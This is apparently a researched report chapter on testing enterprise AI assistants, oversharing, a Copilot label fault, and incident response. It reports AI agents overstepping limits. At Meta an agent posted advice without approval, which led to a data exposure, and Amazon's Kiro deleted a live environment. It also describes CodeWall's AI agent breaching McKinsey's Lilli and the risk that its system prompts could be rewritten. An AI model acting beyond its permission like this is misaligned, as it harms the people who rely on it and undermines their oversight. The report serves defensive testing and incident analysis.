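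Answers to the same question disagreed 10.9% of the time when the documents were the same and 21.1% when they differed, so the extra documents accounted for about 10 percentage points of disagreement. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because some answers improved while others got worse. On 40 questions, the system consistently gave one answer with the small collection and another with the large collection. For example, its answer to a question about the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer changed from the *Devastator* to the *Executor*.

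Some changed answers were better, and others came from questions with more than one reasonable answer. The collection was general web text, which made this system less accurate than it was with no documents, so the 10-point figure is a poor guide to a well-kept company intranet. Ning's procedure is more widely useful than the figure. Before updating an index, a company can freeze everything else, ask each question at least twice with the old and new documents, compare the answers blind, and have someone review the important changes. This offline test would show whether adding a folder of German policies had changed the answers given in Dublin.

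Document changes don't always do damage. *Still Fresh?* (2026) examined 203 questions about programming tools after the documentation had changed and found that 202 still had supporting documents. Search systems also kept roughly the same ranking. This happened because code removed from one project often survived in another. On a company intranet, however, old text that survives elsewhere is a danger because it may be outdated, such as a leave policy from 2023.

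*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can state outdated facts with full confidence. A system that searches for documents only when the model seems unsure will therefore miss many of the facts that most need checking.

Commey recommends pinning the exact model version where the provider allows it and rerunning the tests after every update, however minor. This is good advice, but it wouldn't have prevented the quality losses of August 2025, because the faults were in the software Anthropic used to run the models. An assistant could call the same version of Sonnet 4 on 4 and 31 August and get noticeably different answers.

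### Fixed questions through the production path

A company can find such changes most directly by continuing to ask the live assistant questions with known answers. It might send 100 questions a day from test accounts for different roles, through the same sign-in, permission filter, search index and model service that employees use. Codex's investigators ran tests directly on production systems, and OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as outside users so that they would encounter the same faults.

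A test's chance of reaching a faulty server depends on how its questions are divided into sessions. If 0.8% of new sessions go to the faulty server, 100 questions in 100 separate sessions have a 55% chance of reaching it at least once (1 − 0.992^100). If all the questions share one session and routing is sticky, the chance is about 0.8%. The faulty server may still answer correctly, so the trace should record which server replied. Some test sessions should also be long, or pause for an hour before continuing.

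As with replay, the company should compare today's answers with the baseline question by question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of McNemar's test, which ignores questions where the result hasn't changed. Suppose a test has 500 questions, of which 12 have gone from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. If quality hadn't changed, each of those 15 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 12 going the wrong way would then be about 1.8%, the same as getting at least 12 heads in 15 coin tosses. Comparing only the totals, say 450 right before and 441 now, puts the chance of a drop at least that large at about 18%, which most teams would dismiss as noise.

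The saving varies. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that matching the questions typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.3 to 5.4. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the approximate number is:

questions needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of results that change / (drop in accuracy)²

If 10% of results change between runs, detecting a drop of three percentage points takes about 690 questions.

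When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model again on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the results switched between right and wrong. With different chips or serving software, between 2.4% and 2.8% switched, without a significant loss of accuracy. The team also reports detecting a real drop of only 0.3 points in a larger model, but one of its three tests was not significant, so I would treat a drop that small as the limit of what the method can detect.

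They also suggest dropping questions whose results never change. In one large test set, this removed nearly half the questions but kept more than 85% of the changed results. The method suits a provider checking whether a faster version of a model is still as accurate, but it works less well for an enterprise assistant, because a question the model always gets right can still fail when someone restores an old policy or breaks a permission rule.

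Outsiders also run daily tests of Claude Code. In *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month in early 2026. The tracker's scores could show that results had fallen but not why, and only Anthropic had a record of what it had changed.

A company therefore needs to log every change, with the exact time, alongside its test results. The log should cover prompts, models, search settings, permission rules, documents and the temporary switches that turn features on for some users. The Codex team removed more than 60 of these switches during its investigation and planned to remove 80 more, partly to reduce the number of possible causes. The log should also show when reference answers changed, because an outdated reference answer makes a correct new answer look like an error.

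Overlapping changes make the log harder to interpret. Between 26 March and 7 April 2026, Claude Code had both the lower effort setting and the discarded-reasoning bug. Restoring the effort setting would have improved some sessions, but the bug would have kept affecting others for three more days. Comparing sessions that had been idle with those that had not would have separated the two problems.

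The provider's changes are the hardest to log, because customers know only about the ones it announces. Two methods can detect some unannounced changes. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly requests a single token and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to it. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but only works if the service returns those probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's answers, which it compares with answers collected earlier. Neither method shows whether a change made the assistant worse, so when either one detects a change, the company should run its full set of questions and add an entry to the log.

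## Confidential data reaching the wrong people

An accurate answer can also do harm if it goes to someone with no right to see it. Suppose the Dublin employee asks about parental leave and the reply quotes a colleague's medical certificate. Someone may have shared the folder with the whole company years ago, so the assistant was following the existing permissions. Or a rule that should keep sensitive files away from the assistant may have stopped working. A security hole in the software around the assistant could also let an outsider read the stored files without asking the assistant anything.

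These faults have different owners and need different tests. The organisation sets the permissions, the vendor has to make the protection rule work, and whoever builds the application has to secure it. Confidential data can also leak through prompt injection, which the section on preventing repeats covers.

### Permissions that were too wide

Microsoft lets Copilot show employees only what they already have permission to view, but this doesn't protect HR's case files if everyone has permission to view them. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) lists some usual causes, including sites shared with the whole company, public links and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* (Schafer, 2026),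 a press release for the IT company DAC Systems, points out that people may also keep access granted for a project after the project ends.

Such mistakes used to do little damage because, to find the files, an employee had to know that a site existed, guess which folder mattered and open the documents one by one. An assistant can search everything the employee is allowed to read in one step. Someone who asks, "What is changing in my team next quarter?" could receive a passage from a draft layoff plan without having looked for one. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, and that AI agents don't get tired or frustrated.

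The number of questions matters too, as it does for other rare errors. If one question in 20,000 happens to match an overshared file and employees ask 10,000 questions a day, the assistant will expose the file about once every two days.

The layoff example became popular in December 2026 through a TikTok sketch. In it, Kyler Cheatham, who co-founded a technology advisory firm, plays two colleagues discussing a fictional employee named Brenda. Brenda asked Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals, and it told her that her job would end in February, drawing on a restructuring file marked "Don't Share". Bargury says his company, Zenity, has seen many real cases of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. That is plausible, but he gives no number or details, and Zenity sells products for policing AI agents.

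Surveys show that many companies worry about confidential data reaching the wrong people, but not how often it happens. Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK. Schafer reports that 76% said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, while 43% said they had completed a thorough review of permissions first. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) describes the 43% as a share of organisations that had deployed such tools. If it is a share of everyone surveyed, up to 57% of those with the tools could have done a thorough review (43 ÷ 76).

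*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations in a survey by another vendor, CoreView, had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Neither survey result measures actual exposures.

### Why a clean test environment misses old mistakes

A test environment usually holds documents that someone chose, with permissions that someone set on purpose, so it lacks mistakes such as an HR folder that a manager shared with everyone in 2019. Copying the real documents into the test system reproduces these mistakes only if the company also copies the permissions. New test accounts also lack the group memberships that an employee's account may have collected over ten years.

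Microsoft's recommended rollout has a similar weakness at the start. In the optional pilot phase, Microsoft suggests giving a small group of users Copilot with access to up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. This makes the pilot safe but excludes most of the places where oversharing would do harm, so a pilot without leaks provides almost no evidence about the rest of the company's files.

Microsoft's *Episode 2*, a guide for customers with its more expensive licences, tells administrators to list the 100 most visited sites and run permission reports on them. Starting there is sensible because a mistake on a busy site affects many people. But the list won't include a forgotten project site, and once Copilot can search that site, it can find files there for anyone with access, including people who didn't know the site existed. A company with 5,000 sites would have checked only 2% of them, so it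 should then check the rest, beginning with sites that hold sensitive files and are open to large groups.

Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns that oversharing returns even after a complete review as people create files, join groups and send sharing links, so organisations need to repeat the assessment.

### A protection rule that failed

Some information is off limits to the assistant even when the employee is allowed to read it. In Microsoft 365, a user or administrator can put a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" on an email or file. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy can then block Copilot from processing anything with that label. Without such a policy, the label may not stop Copilot. In an October tutorial, *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) warns of rollouts in which files are labelled "Highly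 Confidential" but no Copilot rule checks for the label.

In early 2026, the rule failed even for customers who had set it up correctly, and Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first reported the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issued an advisory, blamed a "code issue" and began deploying a fix |
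| 10 February | Microsoft said the fix was still rolling out |
| 18 February | Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Microsoft expected to finish the repair by its next update, due on 24 February |
| 20 February | The fix had reached most affected environments |

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) gives the date of the first reports, but the fault may have begun earlier. The technology news site The Stack couldn't establish whether 21 January was when the first complaints arrived or when an update broke the rule.

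The Stack also saw a log showing that Microsoft found the cause and started deploying a patch within three hours of recording the problem on 3 February. The first reports had come thirteen days earlier, so most of the delay before the repair began was the time taken to recognise the fault. Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages" and, according to The Stack, went largely unnoticed for two weeks. An administrator skimming alerts could easily have missed that a security rule had failed.

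Because of a fault, Copilot Chat could show users the content of confidential emails they had written themselves. Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. None of the published reports describes an employee reading a colleague's email this way. The known failure was that Copilot processed text that customers had configured it to exclude. Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which can only mean that the customers' settings hadn't changed, because the policy didn't block those emails.

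Other folders don't appear to have been affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in Sent Items and Drafts, including incoming messages. If so, some of the text it could read was written by other people, though the user had already received it.

England's National Health Service (NHS) listed the fault on a support site. The NHS told the BBC that any emails Copilot processed would stay with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, according to GMX's *Microsoft acknowledges its AI-powered workplace assistant mistakenly accessed and summarised confidential emails*.

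Outsiders can't judge the scale. TechInformed (2026) found that public copies of Microsoft's notices omitted the number of organisations and emails involved and the date the defect entered the software. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed internal boundaries, though it later sent the site the same statement it had given ITPro.

A simple test could have found this fault, since confidential emails routinely end up in Sent Items. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes one such test, in which the tester sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The fix had already reached that account, so the test could only confirm the repair. The reply still revealed that an email about Project Bunny existed,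 which could itself be sensitive if the project were a planned takeover.

Until spring 2026, the rule was also designed to cover only labelled Office files stored in Microsoft 365, not those on a laptop or in another company's cloud storage. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) describes the extension to these other locations. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) later moved the expected completion date from late April to May. Before the extension, a tester who tried only files stored in Microsoft 365 could have wrongly concluded that the label worked everywhere.

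### A security hole around McKinsey's Lilli

Permissions and labels offer no protection if an outsider can bypass the assistant. In March 2026, the security startup CodeWall reported that its AI agent had done this to Lilli, the internal assistant that the consultancy McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started without a password or inside knowledge and had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. The causes were conventional security flaws, since some parts of the system accepted requests without a login and one of them had a long-known type of database flaw.

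CodeWall claims that its agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and told The Stack that it had fixed the problem within hours. McKinsey also said that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

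Both accounts could be true. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian distinguishes between data that someone could have reached, data they opened and data they took. CodeWall's large figures describe data that could have been reached, while McKinsey's statement is about whether data was accessed. Kiledjian notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so the totals might be counts of database rows instead of records that the agent retrieved.

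CodeWall says Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month, and McKinsey had opened the assistant to all employees by October 2023. At 500,000 prompts a month, 29 months of prompts and replies would come to about 29 million messages. A total of 46.5 million is plausible if employees used Lilli more heavily than that, but this rough estimate doesn't show how many messages the agent read.

McKinsey's statement is also limited to client information and doesn't cover employees' data. CodeWall says its agent retrieved live production data, including an employee identifier, and could read individual employees' search histories. The public record establishes that McKinsey had a serious security hole, but not how much data left the company. Both companies have an interest in how the incident is seen, since McKinsey benefits from reassuring its clients, while CodeWall sells automated security testing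 and used its post, which benefits from a dramatic account, to look for customers.

Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions for how it answers, were in the same database. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them for every user without releasing new software, for example to remove restrictions or distort financial advice. Neither company has reported that anyone did so.

An attack like this would be hard to trace from wrong answers alone. If someone changed the leave assistant's instructions so that it always said 16 weeks, HR would still find the right policy in the index, and the trace would show that the search had returned it. If the attacker had edited the instructions without changing their version number, the trace would still show "Prompt 41". CodeWall claims that such a change leaves no log trail, but Kiledjian objects that this depends on the company's database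 logging and version records.

McKinsey's early user tests were unlikely to find the flaw, because people who sign in normally and judge the answers have no reason to check whether part of the system works without signing in. McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* describes nearly a month of testing with 200 employees, followed by a three-month rollout. CodeWall's agent found the flaw for about $20 in model fees. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside security testers had also missed it for more than two years.

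Sources disagree about whether the test was authorized. Price regards McKinsey's public policy for reporting vulnerabilities as permission to test, and says the company reviewed his post and agreed to its publication date. Kiledjian doubts that the policy covered reading a live database with real users' records, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* expresses the same doubt.

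### Matching the tests to the causes

None of the usual checks finds all three kinds of fault.

| Check | Permissions too wide | Failed protection rule | Security hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question from users with different rights | Finds files open to the wrong people | Misses the fault if the user may read the file anyway | Misses it |
| Decoy documents | Find a newly shared folder if it contains a decoy | Find the fault if a decoy is in the affected place | May help if a decoy's text turns up outside the company |
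| Audit of access logs | Finds permitted but suspicious retrievals | Finds labelled text that reached the model | Needs database and server logs |
| Repeated checks of protection rules | Miss the fault | Find it | Miss it |
| Conventional security testing | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Has the best chance, but can still fail |

**Different users.** To look for oversharing, a tester can ask the live assistant, "Who in the Dublin office is on long-term leave, and why?" from the accounts of an HR officer, a payroll clerk, a contractor and someone who joined yesterday. The new joiner's account is especially useful because it belongs to almost no groups, so if the search returns an HR case file, nearly everyone can probably read that file. The tester can also use an account with a long-serving employee's group memberships to catch access that has built up over the years. Questions about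 salaries, disciplinary cases and planned layoffs are useful too. Like shadow logs, the results need strict access limits.

A **decoy** is a harmless document containing an invented phrase that appears nowhere else, such as "Project Heron". The company puts it in the restricted HR folder and asks the assistant about it every day from a test account that has no access to the folder. If the phrase appears among the retrieved passages, someone has widened the permissions or the filter has failed. This test should produce almost no false alarms.

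Testers should also ask the same question from an authorised account, because an unauthorised account would get nothing if the search index had simply lost the document. Each decoy tests only the location where it is stored. A decoy in the Inbox, for example, would have missed the CW1226324 fault, which a decoy in Sent Items would have exposed.

**Protection rules.** To test a rule that blocks Copilot from using a document, Bertram recommends recording Copilot's answer to a prompt before the rule takes effect, then repeating the prompt afterward. Without the first answer, a tester can't tell whether the rule blocked the document or the search never found it. Bertram also tests where the block applies and what still gets through, including citations, file titles and files that users upload with a prompt.

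A company can turn this into a daily check that covers every mail folder, storage location and application where the rule should apply. The check should repeat each question, since the model may not reveal the text every time. If the assistant reveals the decoy in 60% of attempts when the rule is broken, one attempt will miss the fault 40% of the time, but three independent attempts will all miss it about 6% of the time. A customer running this check in January 2026 would probably have found the Copilot fault within a day after it appeared. The check would also have shown when the fix reached that customer's system, which Microsoft's general updates could not.

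An audit of access logs that looks only for denied requests will miss oversharing, because oversharing happens through requests the system allowed. The auditor should instead look for sensitive passages that went to someone outside the department that owns them, though some of those people will have had a good reason to see them.

To find oversharing by its own employees, Microsoft extracts data from Microsoft 365 and analyses it with Purview, its data-protection software. Logs can also be wrong. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* mentions an earlier Copilot glitch, reported in September 2025, that allowed false audit logs. The daily decoy questions make the logs easy to check, since the company knows exactly which requests should appear.

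**Security testing.** The assistant's traces probably won't record an intruder who reads the database directly, as CodeWall's agent did, so the company also needs logs from the database and the servers. After every release, the company should confirm that each part of the application refuses requests without a valid login, including parts the chat window never uses. Automated scanners can do some of this, but a scanner CodeWall tried on Lilli also missed the flaw, so skilled testers, and now AI agents with written permission, should look for flaws too.

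The company should also keep an approved copy of its system prompts in a separate place and compare the live text with it every few minutes. Comparing version numbers isn't enough, because an intruder who can rewrite a prompt may leave its number unchanged.

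## Responding to an incident

When a check or a complaint reveals a fault, the company has to stop the harm, find the people the fault affected, and correct what they did because of it. In Meta's March 2026 incident, for example, the harm came from an employee who followed an AI agent's advice.

### What happened at Meta

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent posted its reply on the forum without approval, although only the engineer should have seen it. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could open company and user data they had no right to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

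The Information first reported the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report. Accounts of the duration differ slightly. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives it as more than two hours.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton also said that the agent only posted inaccurate advice, which a person could have done, and that the employee knew the reply came from a bot. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

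### Receiving the report and preserving the trace

Major cloud providers typically handle an incident in four steps: detection, triage (assigning it to a team), diagnosis and mitigation. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps and uses them to analyse incidents at Microsoft. They work well for an outage, which ends for everyone when the service comes back. But a wrong answer can keep doing harm after the assistant is fixed, because employees who received it may still believe it. A company running an assistant therefore also has to find those employees and tell them the answer was wrong.

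Many first reports will come from people. Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents in Microsoft's records, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. Employees need an easy way to report a bad answer, such as a button that attaches the trace. Someone also has to read the reports promptly to avoid a delay like the thirteen-day one in the Copilot label fault.

A report may describe a serious problem before anyone knows its cause. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees who worried that Muse, its consumer agent, might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. If employees report the same suspicion about an internal assistant, their employer should investigate that day instead of waiting for a second complaint.

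Reports from people are also harder to route. At Microsoft, 14.3% of generative AI incidents reported by people had to move to another team, compared with about 9% of those detected by monitors. As with an alert, one person should own the case until its cause is clear, even if several teams investigate.

**Preserving the trace.** The investigator should save the evidence before anyone changes the system, because a rollback can replace the faulty index, and a colleague trying to help may delete the outdated policy or correct the folder's permissions. The record should include the trace, and the document and its permissions as they were at the time of the incident. If the company deletes traces automatically, it also has to suspend deletion of traces from the affected period. In a case like Meta's, someone should copy the forum post, its replies and the settings the employee changed before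 removing the post.

This shouldn't delay containment by much. If an assistant is showing HR case files to the whole company, the team can block the folder immediately and copy its old permissions from a backup.

### Assigning a severity level

The severity level determines who works on the incident and how soon. A sensible scale is based on how much harm has occurred or could occur, how many people it affects, whether it is still happening and whether anyone can undo it. Adobe's severity levels are useful for choosing what to improve, but they don't measure damage.

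| Invented incident | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|
| One employee got the wrong number of weeks and noticed | Correct the policy source within a few days |
| Sixty employees may have received the old leave policy | Contain it today and start contacting them |
| The assistant is quoting medical certificates to colleagues | Call the on-duty team immediately and block the source |

The team should set a provisional severity level based on what could have happened, then revise it as evidence arrives. Meta rated the incident SEV1 while saying that no user data was mishandled, so it evidently didn't require proof of misuse for a high rating. Waiting for proof would have delayed the response, because checking the access logs takes time.

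Rating an incident as low-severity can leave a wrong answer in use for a long time. In Microsoft's records, low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve because engineers left them until later. That delay may be acceptable for a slow page, but a wrong answer about employee leave can affect more people every week. The company should set a date to review each low-severity incident and raise its severity if it now affects more employees.

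### Containment and its costs

Containment stops further harm before the team has a permanent fix. Switching the assistant off is one of several options, and each has drawbacks.

| Action | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a data source | The source is outdated or overshared | Employees lose its correct answers too, and the assistant may answer from a worse source |
| Disable a tool | The assistant posts, sends or changes things wrongly | Staff do the work by hand and may have to finish half-completed tasks |
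| Disable a feature | The fault affects only one feature, such as file uploads | Everyone loses the feature, including people the fault didn't affect |
| Restore an earlier prompt | The fault began with a prompt change | Problems that the new prompt had fixed come back |
| Restore an earlier model | The new model behaves worse | The old model may be unavailable, or may not suit the current prompt |
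| Restore an earlier index | An index update lost or corrupted documents | Deleted documents and old permissions may return |
| Shut down the assistant | Serious harm continues and nobody knows why | All employees lose it, and some will use personal AI accounts instead |

Suppose employees ask 200 questions a day about parental leave and 20 get a wrong answer. Switching off all leave answers would prevent the 20 errors but send 200 questions to HR. At five minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day. Removing the 2023 policy from the index would cause almost no disruption, but it would work only if that policy had caused all the errors. The team could start by switching off leave answers, then restore them after confirming the cause.

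The right choice also depends on how serious the harm is. Seventeen hours of HR work is a lot for preventing minor errors that employees can easily correct, but little for preventing the disclosure of medical certificates.

After containing the fault, the team should repeat the original question using the affected employee's role. Removing a document from the intranet doesn't necessarily remove its passages from the search index. An employee who continues an old conversation may also get the wrong figure again, because the earlier answer is still in the model's input. The team may have to close those conversations or add a correction to them.

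At Meta, disabling the agent's ability to post would have prevented more unapproved replies, but it wouldn't have ended the data exposure, because an employee had already acted on the agent's advice. Someone still had to restore the data's protections.

### Finding the people affected

To find everyone who may have received the 16-week answer, the investigator should search the traces for the version of the policy that caused it. Searching only for "16 weeks" would miss replies such as "sixteen weeks" or "you need to return on 14 March". If the company has already deleted the conversations, it should use the technical records to identify and contact every employee whose question retrieved the old policy.

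An incident that exposes data affects both the people who saw the information and the people it describes. If six employees received passages from a colleague's medical certificate, the company has to tell the colleague and ask the six what they did with the information. The traces show who received the answer, but not whether anyone took a screenshot or forwarded it.

Answers also spread outside the assistant. A manager may paste the 16-week figure into a team email, and employees who never used the assistant may rely on it. In Meta's case, the agent posted its advice on a forum where other people could read it. The investigator would therefore need the forum's access records as well as the agent's trace, and would need to check whether other readers made similar changes.

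### Correcting answers that people acted on

A direct message to each affected employee is better than a general notice that "some leave answers may have been inaccurate", which leaves people to work out whether it applies to them. The message should give the wrong figure, the right figure, the date of the conversation and what the employee should do next. HR should first contact employees who are due back at work soon, preferably by phone, and then those whose leave is still months away.

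Some people will already have lost something. If an employee returned four weeks early, telling them about the 20-week entitlement doesn't restore that time. HR has to decide whether they can take the remaining weeks later, and who pays for childcare they arranged or travel they cancelled. The company should make these decisions consistently, instead of offering a remedy only to employees who complain.

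Someone needs to reverse any technical change, check for side effects and find out whether employees still have downloaded files or open copies. The team also needs to correct the advice wherever people can find it. On a forum, attaching a correction to the original post will help readers who return to it, while deleting the post would leave them remembering the wrong answer.

The company should track how many people have received their corrections and acted on them. If it contacts 60 employees and 52 reply, the other eight still need a call. If the company closed the incident once it had sent the messages, it would count those eight cases as resolved even if the employees were on leave and hadn't opened their work email.

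### Restoring service and repairing the cause

Before restoring a disabled source or feature, the team should repeat the failed request, run the ordinary test set and check that allowed questions still work. It can then reopen the feature to a small group, as with any other change. A restored leave assistant should give the right answer to the Dublin employee, a contractor and someone in Munich, and should still refuse to show any of them a colleague's case file.

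Chen and colleagues studied how engineers end incidents in practice. They collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models. For comparison, they collected an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. They then examined the causes and fixes of a smaller group of high-severity incidents with detailed records. Company policy prevented them from publishing the exact numbers.

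Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out chips and network failures, caused 27.2% of the high-severity incidents. Configuration problems caused 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1% and operating errors by staff 12.7%. The next table shows how the incidents ended.

| Fix | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised fix | 22.4% | Block a user who is bypassing a limit |
| Automatic recovery | 19.7% | Retry until the service responds normally |
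| Rollback | 15.2% | Restore an earlier software version |
| Configuration change | 13.0% | Disable a faulty feature or raise a limit |
| Infrastructure change | 12.1% | Restart or add servers |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% | Change a prompt or switch to a stable model |
| Code change | 7.6% | Remove invisible characters from requests |

Code bugs caused more than 20% of the incidents, but code changes ended fewer than 8% of them. Engineers often chose a faster fix, such as a rollback, because writing and releasing new code takes time. This is sensible during an incident, but the bug can remain after the service recovers. The company needs a separate task for the permanent repair, with an owner and a deadline.

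Generative AI incidents took about 72% longer to resolve than incidents in other services, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, which doesn't match those averages. Microsoft didn't disclose the length of a unit, so people outside the company can't convert these figures into hours.

Incidents with a troubleshooting guide took less time to resolve. Chen and colleagues plausibly credit the guides, but familiar problems are also more likely to have a guide and may be easier to fix. Monitors raised false alarms 11.0% of the time for generative AI services, compared with 3.8% for other services. Simply adding alerts could therefore slow engineers down.

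These figures describe cloud services, so they don't show how often internal assistants fail or how long companies take to correct their answers. About half of the high-severity incidents involved slow or failing services, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters. If an assistant correctly summarised an outdated leave policy, Microsoft's cloud service would have worked as intended and might have no incident to record. The data are also old, from a time when nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and monitoring has probably improved since.

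### Writing the postmortem

A postmortem should explain how the fault led to harm, why existing checks didn't stop it, and how the response went. Most of this is missing from the public record of Meta's incident.

| Question | What is publicly known | What a full postmortem would need |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong with the advice? | It was inaccurate | The original question, the reply and the specific error |
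| Why did the agent post it? | It posted without approval | Its permissions, and whether an approval step existed |
| What did the employee do? | They followed the advice | The exact change and any tests or reviews before it |
| When did the exposure begin and end? | It lasted about two hours | When it began, when someone noticed and when access ended |
| Who saw the data? | Unauthorised staff could access it, and Meta reports no evidence of exploitation | How many people had access, and what each of them opened |
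| Did anyone else follow the advice? | No published account answers this | A list of readers and a search for similar changes |

Knowing how long detection and repair each took would help Meta decide what to improve. If the exposure went unnoticed for 100 minutes and the repair took ten, faster detection would help most. If those times were swapped, Meta would need a faster way to undo such changes.

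Meta's statement that no user data was mishandled also needs more detail. It could mean that nobody opened the data, or that some employees opened it but did nothing improper. Access logs could show whether anyone opened it, but only if the affected systems recorded every file that someone opened. The statement doesn't cover company data.

The agent posted its advice without approval, when the engineer should have decided whether to post it. The post gave the advice a wider audience, so describing the incident as only a response to a question is incomplete. Clayton is right that a person could have given the same bad advice, but a person would also have had to decide to post it, and The Verge points out that they might have tested it first or used better judgment.

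### Why scoring the answer isn't enough

A grader who saw only the agent's reply would mark it wrong, which is correct but explains little of the incident. The reply caused harm because an employee acted on it and no later check stopped the change. The number of harmful changes depends on all three steps:

harmful changes = answers × share wrong × share that employees act on × share that later checks miss

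Suppose two departments each ask an assistant 10,000 technical questions, and 2% of the answers are wrong. Employees in each department act on half of their 200 wrong answers. In one department, a second engineer reviews every change and catches 90% of the errors, so ten harmful changes get through. The other department has no review, so all 100 get through, even though the assistant was equally accurate in both.

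Scoring only the answer would also miss the agent's other failure, which was posting without approval. If its advice had been right, it would still have received full marks. The grader would need to see the tool calls and permissions as well as the text.

To learn how people respond to wrong advice, an investigator should ask the employee what they thought the agent had checked, whether they tested the change and what made the advice convincing. Clayton said a disclaimer identified the reply as automated and the employee's response showed they knew this, but the disclaimer didn't prevent the mistake. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such notices fail.

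Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. His company has a commercial interest in such risks, but his point is consistent with Meta's account. Restricting the agent's access to sensitive data would not have prevented this incident if the employee had the access needed to make the change.

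The language-model-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) omits the employee's action and attributes the exposure to the agent's advice and unapproved behaviour. Blaming only the employee would be just as incomplete. ACS's *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue* describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services after its coding assistant, Kiro, chose to delete and rebuild a live environment. Amazon also blamed human error, and staff reportedly had to attend training. A useful postmortem would also examine why one mistaken decision, by a person or an agent, could cause so much damage.

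### Reporting duties in the EU

A company may also have to report an incident to a regulator. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. These include events that directly or indirectly cause death, serious harm to health, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Jones Walker says the deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident.

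Few internal assistants face this duty in December 2026. Article 73 took effect in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. On a plain reading, Article 73 therefore has no high-risk systems to apply to yet.

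| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor a high-risk system after release | The system's provider | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| Report a serious incident involving a high-risk system | The system's provider | No practical effect before December 2027 |
| Report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | In force |
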